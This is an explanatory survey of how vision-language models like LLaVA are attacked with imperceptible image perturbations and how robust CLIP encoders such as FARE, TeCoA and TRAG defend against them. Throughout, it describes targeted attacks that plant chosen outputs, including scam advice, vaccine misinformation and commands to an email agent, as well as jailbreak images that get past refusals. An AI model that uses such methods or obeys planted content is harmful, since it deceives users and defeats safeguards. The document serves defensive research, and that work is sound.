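# Robust image encoders and the safety of vision-language models

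## How an image reaches the language model and how it can do harm

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask what is in it, or give it a receipt and ask for the total. Research papers commonly call such systems VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs. In most of them, a separate neural network called an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model takes as input.

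An attacker can greatly change an image encoder's output by slightly altering a picture's pixel values in a computed pattern, called a perturbation, while the picture looks the same to a person. In an ordinary image classifier, this produces a wrong label. In a vision-language model, it can produce a sentence the attacker chose or make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One proposed defence is to train the encoder so that perturbations barely alter its output, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. How much this improves safety depends on the image's route through the system and on which part of the input contains the harmful content.

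### From pixels to answer

LLaVA, an open model that many studies of robust encoders build on, is a convenient example because it has few parts. The first version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, through a single matrix. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and raises the image resolution.

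Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a busy street and asks for a description. The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the encoder receives 338,688 numbers. It divides the picture into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and processes them through 24 layers. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, which gives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

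The language model cannot use these directly, because its own word vectors have a different length. The connecting network, called the projector, maps each image vector to the right length, 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* describes. In the original LLaVA the whole operation is one line:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $W$ the projection matrix and $H_v$ the result. The projected vectors then join the vectors for the words of the user's question in a single sequence. From that sequence the language model, 32 layers deep in the smaller version that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes, generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It has no other access to the street. If the 576 vectors are wrong, nothing further along can correct them by going back to the picture.

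Training takes two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Accounts differ on how much of the language model changes in the second stage. Liu and colleagues updated all its weights. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes most of it as frozen, and Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, train only a small set of added weights. In all three accounts, the encoder stays frozen in both stages, at least by default.

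So a finished LLaVA contains the CLIP image encoder exactly as its makers downloaded it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs share a space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training computes the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of all $N \times N$ image-text combinations, then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones score low. The batches were very large, at 32,768 pairs each. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped this approach because the model learned too slowly.

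After this training, a picture of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" have similar vectors. CLIP can therefore sort pictures into classes it never had labels for, by encoding a phrase for each class and picking the phrase nearest to the picture. LLaVA uses only the image half of CLIP. The matching objective doesn't penalise an encoder whose output changes sharply when the pixels change slightly, and CLIP's output does change sharply. Malik and colleagues compared the projected vectors of clean images with those of attacked versions of the same images, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.53, where 1 would mean the same direction.

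### How far a pixel may move

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how much an attacker may change. The usual one is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 4/255, a pixel value of 120 may move anywhere between 116 and 124. A value of 2 may move only between 0 and 6, since no value can go below zero. For an original image $x$ and a perturbed one $z$, the rule is

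$$\max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

which papers write as a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The rule limits the size of each change and says nothing about their number. All 338,688 values may move at once, each in whichever direction helps the attacker, and this is how changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect on the encoder.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, consider perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible, but think a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255. At 64/255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 56 to 184, and people can see the perturbation without looking closely.

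### How an attacker finds the change

Random noise within the budget has little effect. An attacker has to find a specific pattern that does harm, and how they find it depends on what they know.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would make a chosen answer more likely. This works well on images because pixel values vary almost continuously, whereas text consists of discrete tokens that can't be changed by small amounts. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target model.

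CLIP's popularity makes it easier for an attack on one model to work on another. OpenFlamingo, also an open vision-language model, uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and a different connection between encoder and language model. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbed images against OpenFlamingo, at 4/255, and fed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's score for agreement with human captions fell from 115.5 to 25.5. They conclude that a shared encoder exposes even closed models to attack, though they tested only open ones.

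The meaning of "black-box" varies somewhat. Malik and colleagues use it for an attacker who has all the weights and gradients and lacks only the random noise that the defender adds to each image.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack only has to spoil the answer; a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For classifiers, as *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) defines the terms, that means any wrong label or one chosen wrong label. A vision-language model produces a string of tokens, so the attacker works with the loss on a whole string:

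$$L(x, p, y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ is the text prompt and $y$ is an answer. The loss is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. An untargeted attacker sets $y$ to the correct answer and searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. A targeted attacker sets $y$ to the sentence they want the model to produce and searches for the perturbation within the budget that lowers the loss most.

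The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its predecessor took one big step in the direction of the gradient, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that this single step underestimates how vulnerable a model is. PGD takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

At each step the algorithm computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount α, and resets any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value (the operation $\Pi$). With α = 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient is always positive rises to 121, 122, 123, 124 and then stays at 124. A targeted attack uses the same procedure with the sign of the step reversed.

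In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture helped make PGD the default attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

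PGD can still fail, and when it does, a weak model looks robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss. Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss found has stalled. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein combined APGD with two other attacks and ran the set on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but a couple of cases, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. Most of the robustness figures for vision-language models come from APGD.

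### Three places where the harm can sit

Robust image encoders are meant to defend against perturbed images. A person looking at such an image sees a street, a pizza, or two horses in snow, and the harm comes entirely from the computed pattern of pixel changes. The accompanying text may be harmless, such as a request for a caption.

An image can also carry harm in its visible content. For example, a user might photograph a handwritten demand for bomb-making instructions and type "please answer the question in the picture". The image contains no perturbation for an encoder to resist, and a better encoder conveys the demand to the language model more faithfully.

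The harm can also be in the text while the image is harmless, as when a user uploads a holiday photo and asks how to build a bomb. The request never passes through the image encoder, so whether the model refuses depends on the language model's own training.

Real attacks combine these. A jailbreak image is meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In most of the research, it is a perturbed image that the attacker sends with a harmful text request. Some of the resulting harm would have occurred with the text alone, which matters a lot when counting results.

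### Who is attacking whom

The budget makes sense only for an attacker who has to hide the change from a user. For example, a third party might put a perturbed image on a website, where an honest user finds it and asks a vision-language model to describe it. If the image looks doctored, the user may discard it or distrust the answer. The attacker must therefore keep the change small, and the budget is a proxy for what the user would notice. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this attack on LLaVA, trying to make it output sentences such as a warning to sell one's stocks, a false claim about vaccines, an invitation to visit a link and a command to an email program. With the original CLIP encoder and a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded.

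The attacker can also be the user, such as someone who wants the bomb recipe and makes the image himself. He doesn't have to hide the changes from anyone, so he can use a perturbation of 16/255 or 64/255, or start from grey static and change every pixel as far as its range allows. Schlarmann and colleagues observe that earlier work on jailbreak images allowed large perturbations, in contrast to their own stealth setting, and they go up to 64/255 when they test jailbreak images themselves. The perturbation budget does not restrain such a user, because it describes what a victim would overlook, and no victim looks at the image in this attack. A filter on uploads might restrain him somewhat.

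Researchers usually train robust encoders against perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255. These budgets match the threat from a third party, who has to keep the changes to an image hidden. The encoders protect against a user, who can make visible changes, only if their robustness extends well past the training budget, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### What the studies count

CIDEr is the usual score for captions. It compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same picture, counts the words and short phrases they share, and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. Scores can exceed 100. VQA accuracy is the measure for questions about images. An answer earns full credit if at least three of the people who answered the same question gave it, and partial credit if only one or two did. Schlarmann and colleagues found that on clean images,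 LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP scores 115.5 CIDEr on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and 74.5% on the question set VQAv2.

Both scores under attack depend on how hard the attacker searched. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA with the original CLIP at 8/255 and recorded 26.34% on VQAv2 after a single APGD run per image. A stronger series of runs on the same model with the same budget reduced the score to zero. Both scores also measure usefulness, which only partly overlaps with safety. A caption loses points whether it mistakes a horse for a dog or sends the reader to a fraudulent website.

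Attack success rate, the share of targeted attacks that produce the sentence the attacker chose, measures harm more closely. Schlarmann and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output contains that exact string. This criterion is easy to check but rather strict, since a near-paraphrase of the false vaccine claim would count as a failure.

The relevant measure for jailbreak images is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Schlarmann and colleagues gave 40 such requests to LLaVA with the original CLIP. It answered 12 with an unperturbed image and 24 with an image perturbed at 16/255. The baseline harm rate is therefore 30%, and the attack-induced harm is the 12 additional answers. A defence that completely cancelled the perturbation would still leave the model answering 12 of the 40 requests.

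### What a robust encoder could change

The question is which kinds of harm become less common when developers make only the encoder robust. End-to-end safety, meaning how rarely the whole model gives harmful answers whatever the form of the input, is broader than encoder robustness. The pipeline gives some reason to expect a gap between the two.

If a robust encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a perturbed image as for the clean one, the language model receives nearly the same input and should give nearly the same answer. The third party's planted sentence should disappear. The harmful-answer rate with the user's jailbreak image should drop back towards the baseline, as long as the robustness holds at the larger perturbation budgets he can use. Photographed and typed demands for bomb-making instructions should get through as before. If the model started to refuse the typed demand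 after a change of encoder, the cause would have to be some side effect of the new image vectors on the language model.

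## How an image encoder is trained to resist perturbations

Developers make most robust encoders by adversarial fine-tuning, which means taking CLIP's trained image encoder and training it a little further on images that they perturb as they go. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimizes. The choice of loss matters a good deal because the language model learned to work with the original CLIP's vectors and will now receive different ones. Developers can also train a robust encoder from scratch, but *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that this takes much more computation.

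### A minimum over a maximum

In ordinary training, a network processes a picture, the software computes the loss, and a small change to the weights lowers it. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form, inserts an attack before each change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|z_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, $x_i$ for a training picture and $z_i$ for a perturbed version of it. For each training picture, the inner maximum selects the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage to the current encoder. Developers can't compute this exactly, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD. For the outer minimum, they make an ordinary weight update on the perturbed picture. They have to attack the encoder again for each new batch, since each update changes it and a perturbation that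 fooled it earlier may no longer work.

Ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network for every pass that changes the weights. Even so, this training takes far less compute than training CLIP did. Schlarmann and colleagues use ten steps and go through ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, twice. They estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. Their estimate is consistent with a count that includes the attack steps, which gives roughly 28 million passes, against 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 rounds over 400 million pictures.

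### TeCoA: training against class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the method that later work measures itself against. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, takes ImageNet pictures with their labels. CLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen, turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector for each of the 1,000 classes. The loss then compares the perturbed picture with all the phrases at once. In the form that Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, give it, the loss for one picture with the correct class $y$ is

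$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder, $t_k$ the phrase for class $k$, and $\tau$ a constant carried over from CLIP's own training.

Suppose there are three classes and $\tau$ is 0.01. A clean picture of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.28 with "dog", 0.22 with "cat" and 0.20 with "truck". The formula turns these into a probability of 99.7% for "dog" and a loss of about 0.003. If an attacker swaps the scores for "dog" and "cat", the probability of "dog" falls to 0.2% and the loss rises to 6. Training changes the weights until swaps like this are hard to find, so the encoder still places a perturbed picture of a dog closest to the word "dog".

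Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points compared with the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the encoder had not trained on. They also tried keeping the encoder's weights fixed and training a visual prompt, a small learned addition to the input. Changing the weights worked better when the loss compared images with text, and the visual prompt worked better when it didn't.

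Schlarmann and colleagues see two faults in this loss. Its text vectors represent only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the encoder's output for anything outside those classes without increasing the loss. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the original CLIP classifies 77.9% of clean pictures correctly, while a TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 classifies only 37.9% correctly.

Schlarmann and colleagues also object that the loss doesn't constrain the length of the embedding (the encoder's output vector), because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If training changed an embedding from (6, 8) to (60, 80), every cosine would stay the same, and so would the loss. But a vision-language model uses the vectors at their full length, so its projector would receive inputs ten times larger than those it was trained on. They note that retraining the projector could fix this,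 but they see no easy fix for the distortion of unseen classes.

### FARE: keeping the vectors where CLIP put them

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method does away with labels and text. FARE, which stands for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, needs pictures and two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one frozen ($\phi_{\text{Org}}$) and one in training ($\phi$). With $z$ ranging over every picture within the budget of the clean picture $x$, the loss is

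$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{z} \, \lVert \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) - \phi(z) \rVert^2$$

The frozen copy of CLIP encodes the clean picture, and the resulting vector is the target. PGD then searches for the perturbed picture whose vector, in the copy being trained, is farthest from the target. The weight update moves that vector closer to the target. If training goes well, the new encoder gives a perturbed picture roughly the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one.

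The formula needs no separate term for clean pictures, because the unperturbed picture is itself within the budget and its distance from the target can't exceed the maximum. Pushing the maximum towards zero therefore also pushes $\phi(x)$ towards $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$, in length as well as direction. The training can also protect against attacks that weren't used in it, such as the planted advice to sell one's stocks, because they all have to change the encoder's output.

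A theorem (their Theorem 3.1) ties the distance in the loss to the cosines that CLIP uses for classification. For any picture $x$ and text $t$,

$$|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

where $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. Take a two-dimensional case. The original embedding is (6, 8), with length 10, and the text vector points along the first axis, so the cosine is 0.6. Fine-tuning moves the embedding by 1, to (7, 8), whose length is about 10.63. The theorem allows the cosine to change by at most 2/10.63, or 0.19. It actually goes from 0.60 to 0.66.

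The proof scales both image vectors to length 1 and uses the fact that the cosine can't change by more than the distance between the scaled vectors. The factor of 2 appears because the displacement counts once for itself and once for the change in length it may cause. The two vectors don't have to come from the same image, so the bound also holds between the new encoder's vector for a perturbed $z$ and the old encoder's vector for a clean $x$.

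The bound is loose, however. Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the embeddings of 500 clean ImageNet pictures. For the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, the mean squared distance was 32.7, a displacement of about 5.7. In the dog example above, the cosines of the right class and the nearest wrong one differed by 0.06. To guarantee that two classes this close could not swap places, the theorem would have to limit the change in each cosine to 0.03. With a displacement of 5.7, that would require an embedding of length about 380. The theorem is probably best taken as a reason for choosing this loss, and tests are needed to show how well the loss works.

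In the same measurements, FARE's embeddings stayed much closer to the original CLIP's than TeCoA's did. When Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed the pictures at 4/255, the original CLIP's embeddings moved by a mean squared distance of 903.8. For the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, the distance from the original embedding was 292.7 on clean pictures and 335.0 on perturbed ones. For the FARE encoder trained at the same budget, it was 47.6 on clean pictures and 81.9 on perturbed ones. TeCoA's embeddings are thus fairly stable under attack, but they lie far from those the projector was trained on.

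Schlarmann and colleagues trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with PGD steps of 1/255. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones barely changed the results. CLIP produces patch vectors and one summary vector for the whole image, the class token. FARE's loss compares only the class token, even though LLaVA reads the patch vectors, which it takes from the second-to-last layer. Early experiments with all the vectors in the loss used more memory and computation and brought no improvement, so the researchers left the patch vectors out. The patch vectors therefore become robust only as a by-product, presumably because the class token draws on them.

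### What the two encoders recognise

Zero-shot classification is the most direct test of an encoder, since no language model is involved. The encoder has to match pictures to class names from datasets it did not train on. Schlarmann and colleagues used 13 such datasets and attacked 1,000 pictures from each with two versions of APGD, at 100 iterations per version. A superscript marks the training budget, so FARE⁴ is the encoder they trained at 4/255. These are their average accuracies, in per cent:

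| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On clean pictures, FARE scores about seven points higher than TeCoA at either training budget. Under attack, this advantage mostly disappears. FARE² does worse than TeCoA² when the attack exceeds the training budget. FARE⁴ leads by half a point at 4/255, but only because of one dataset, PCAM, which has just two possible answers. FARE⁴ scores at chance level on PCAM, with 50.0% on clean pictures and 50.2% on attacked ones, while TeCoA⁴ drops to 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE's advantage is therefore that it damages CLIP less for about the same robustness.

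The FARE paper's comparison with TeCoA doesn't seem to handicap TeCoA. The paper had to train its own TeCoA encoder because LLaVA uses ViT-L/14, and Mao and colleagues had published only a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. As a check, the paper also fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 with TeCoA's loss and the paper's own settings. This encoder scored 70.3% on clean ImageNet pictures, compared with 54.6% for the published one, and did about equally well on the other datasets under attack.

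### Sim-CLIP: two moving copies

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, keep FARE's general idea of matching a perturbed picture to its clean version, and change what the match is between. Their method encodes both pictures with the same encoder, the one in training. This is a siamese arrangement, two branches with shared weights. With $R_c$ for the clean picture's vector and $R_p$ for the perturbed one's, the loss is

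$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\right]$$

The operation sg, for stop-gradient, makes the software treat a vector as a constant. Without it, an encoder could get a perfect score by giving every picture the same vector. Every pair would then have a cosine of 1, but the vectors would carry no information about the pictures. With stop-gradient, one half of the loss moves the first vector towards the second, which is held fixed, and the other half does the reverse. Earlier methods avoided this collapse with very large batches or an additional, slowly updated encoder, both of which take more memory. Hossain and Imteaj train with batches of 64 pictures, again for two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps.

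The two formulas don't support their argument against FARE, which is that squared distances become uninformative in high-dimensional spaces and that a loss based on them favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning.

FARE measures distance between embeddings, not pixels. Hossain and Imteaj note that their cosine loss amounts to a squared distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, with the same number of dimensions. Their loss therefore removes length from the comparison, which Schlarmann and colleagues had objected to TeCoA discarding.

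Sim-CLIP also replaces FARE's frozen target with one that changes during training. Nothing in its loss ties the new encoder to the original CLIP. If the encoder stays close to the original, it is because it starts there and trains briefly at a low learning rate. Hossain and Imteaj obscure this difference by writing FARE's loss with the same encoder on both sides. They also leave unclear what the attack maximises during training, since they call the method label-free but give a formula that uses the true label.

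Sim-CLIP reports that its encoder trained at 4/255 beats its TeCoA and FARE counterparts by an average of 3.4 points when the attack stays within 2/255. For attacks within 4/255, the accuracies it lists for six datasets average 24.4% for Sim-CLIP and 24.0% for FARE, a gap too small to judge much about which loss is better.

### AdPO: preferring the answer to the clean picture

All the losses so far use only the encoder's output. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) runs the training through a language model. It adapts preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to give answers that people prefer and less likely to give ones they reject, but it does not use human judgements to decide which answers are preferred.

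For each training picture, PGD first produces a perturbed version by pushing the encoder's output as far as it can from the original encoder's output on the clean picture, as in FARE. A small vision-language model then describes both versions in answer to a prompt such as "What is the content of the image?" Say that the clean picture yields "a tray with a sandwich and french fries" and the perturbed one "a man riding a skateboard down a ramp". The description of the clean picture becomes the preferred answer, $y_w$, and the other the rejected answer, $y_l$. The loss is

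$$L_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid z, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid z, p)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a frozen copy, $p$ the prompt, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the sandwich by 2 and lowers that of the skateboarder by 3, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

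Liu and colleagues found that this part of the loss preserves performance on clean pictures but does little for robustness. It makes the skateboarder less likely without making anything else more likely. They therefore add a second term, the ordinary next-word loss for the sandwich description given the perturbed picture. Increasing the weight on this term improves robustness but worsens performance on clean pictures.

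Training changes only the encoder's weights, so developers can use the trained encoder in other models. Liu and colleagues trained with a language model of 450 million parameters to save computation, then put the encoder into OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, whose language models are many times larger. They used a language model in training because, they argue, matching embeddings loses detail. In one of their examples, LLaVA with a FARE encoder describes an attacked image of a tray as "a plate of food", while with AdPO's encoder it mentions a sandwich, fries and a salad, although there was no salad.

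### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods use text again but try to avoid TeCoA's distortions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduces QT-AFT, which replaces the class labels with detailed captions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses richer text in the attack, so that the perturbations used in training don't depend on the exact wording of a phrase. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that existing methods always rely on a classification dataset, whereas CLIP learned from pictures with free-form text.

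Cui and colleagues offer an account of why neither FARE nor the text-based methods had settled the matter. Call the shift in a picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, the drift $\Delta r$. FARE-like losses penalise drift equally in every direction:

$$\Delta r^\top I \, \Delta r$$

Moving an embedding in some directions, however, hardly affects which phrase is nearest, while moving it in others can change the nearest phrase from "dog" to "cat". Another family of methods trains the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities over a list of class names. This concentrates the penalty on directions that separate one listed class from another, and mostly on classes to which CLIP gave a high probability for the picture. It doesn't protect directions that matter only for unlisted classes.

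The TRAG method replaces the identity matrix $I$ with a matrix $M_x$ that depends on the picture. TRAG builds this matrix from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. It varies the text encoder's input slightly around each name and records in which directions the text vector moves and how far. Directions in which the vector moves a lot get a heavier penalty, on the theory that meanings vary in those directions. For a given picture, TRAG averages the 1,000 resulting matrices, with more weight on the names whose text vectors are similar to the picture's vector in the original CLIP. It adds the penalty to TeCoA's loss in the usual min-max training.

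In two dimensions, suppose $M_x$ puts a weight of 1.6 on the first axis and 0.4 on the second. A drift of (0.4, 0.3) then gives a loss of 0.29, and a drift of (0.3, 0.4) gives a loss of 0.21. A FARE-like loss would be 0.25 for both.

Cui and colleagues trained seven methods on ImageNet and compared them on 16 datasets, attacking with two versions of APGD at 20 iterations each. For the ViT-L/14 encoder, with training and attack both at 2/255, the average accuracies in per cent are:

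| Method | What the loss holds the encoder to | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | correct class name | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | CLIP's text-guided attention | 60.8 | 40.3 |
| PMG-AFT | class name and CLIP's probabilities | 63.9 | 43.4 |
| FARE | CLIP's embedding | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| QT-AFT | CLIP's embedding and captions | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| AGFT | CLIP's probabilities, softened | 67.4 | 46.8 |
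| TRAG | class name and weighted drift | 70.8 | 49.5 |

Cui and colleagues, who developed TRAG, ran this comparison, and its 16 datasets include ImageNet, on which TRAG trains with labels and FARE without. For the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, where they report a score for each dataset, leaving out ImageNet reduces TRAG's lead over its closest rival from 2.5 points to 1.7 on clean pictures and from 1.5 to 1.0 under attack. Progress since TeCoA therefore looks real but modest. Even the best of these encoders misclassifies half the pictures when the perturbation is too small to see. At 4/255, where only ViT-B/32 scores exist, TRAG correctly classifies 54.6% of clean pictures and 22.2% of attacked ones, compared with 47.7% and 17.9% for FARE.

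*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255. In Cui and colleagues' tests, TRAG leads FARE by a similar margin, 5.7 points, at the same budget, though the datasets and attacks differ.

An encoder's classification scores also don't reliably predict how well it will work inside a vision-language model. AGFT scores higher than FARE under attack in the table, yet Cui and colleagues found that LLaVA captions pictures much worse with AGFT's encoder than with FARE's. A likely reason is that AGFT moves the embeddings much farther from the original CLIP's, which doesn't affect comparison with class names but does a lot of harm when the embeddings go to a projector trained on CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) gives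 the practical aim as tuning the encoder once and swapping it into the finished model, because tuning separately for each task would take too many resources.

Researchers have studied the text encoder much less. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes it robust with a method called LEAF and pairs it with FARE's image encoder. When an attacker may change one character, LEAF raises accuracy on AG-News, a set of news texts, from 44.5% to 63.3%. This should help systems that use both of CLIP's encoders, such as image search, but it doesn't help LLaVA, which uses only the image encoder.

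### What the losses leave out

None of these losses contains a term for harm or refusal. For the photographed demand for bomb-making instructions, FARE's target is the vector the original CLIP produced, so perfect training would leave the demand as readable to the model as before. TeCoA would pull the picture's embedding towards the nearest ImageNet class. This might make the handwriting harder to read, but only as a side effect that would apply equally to a handwritten shopping list.

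AdPO comes closest to an exception, because its training involves a language model. But the preferred answer is the one the model gave for the unperturbed picture, so if the model complied with a harmful request there, that compliance would become the answer to imitate. This doesn't arise in practice, because during training the model is only asked to describe ImageNet photographs, which gives it nothing to refuse.

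Hossain and Imteaj (2024) hypothesise in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* that Sim-CLIP's training will also work against jailbreak images, because attackers compute many of those with the same kind of gradients. The training could plausibly counter the perturbation in the image, but it does not affect the typed request.

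## Putting a robust encoder into a finished model

A developer can replace the weights of the original CLIP encoder in LLaVA with those of a robust encoder from FARE or TeCoA and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This plug-in encoder doesn't require retraining LLaVA, and it can be used in every model that contains the same CLIP encoder. However, the projector and the language model may process the new vectors incorrectly.

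### Why the swap can work

To replace CLIP in a finished model, an encoder must be more than accurate and robust. It also has to produce nearly the same numbers as CLIP, in the same positions. If a new encoder swapped two of CLIP's numbers, so that (6, 8) became (8, 6) for every picture, its vectors would hold as much information as before. But the projector would multiply each swapped number by a weight meant for the other, and the language model would receive a garbled picture. Small differences are tolerable. With the original LLaVA's linear projector $W$, moving an image vector by $\delta$ moves the language model's input by $W\delta$, so a small enough shift does little harm.

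FARE's loss rewards this closeness. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that an encoder with a loss of zero could replace CLIP without hurting performance. FARE encoders don't reach zero, and their loss covers only the class token, so the only way to find out how well the swap works is to test whole models.

An experiment in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* supports the argument. The paper's method, DAFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss. This term pulls a perturbed picture's embedding towards the text vector of its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The paper also trains encoders with each term alone and attacks all of them at 2/255. In zero-shot classification, the caption term alone scored 33.7% and FARE's term alone scored 37.7%. Inside LLaVA, where the encoder has to suit an existing projector,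 the gap was wider, with average caption scores of 30.1 and 39.2. The two terms together did best, with 38.9% in classification and 41.5 in captioning.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that FARE is stronger on new datasets and TeCoA on the class names it was trained with. They train an encoder with each method together, keep the two from diverging, and average their weights into a single encoder. They report that the combined encoder outperforms both.

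The plug-in idea also works, at least in principle, for models that control robots. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains only the encoder of such a model, so that its output for an attacked camera image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean image.

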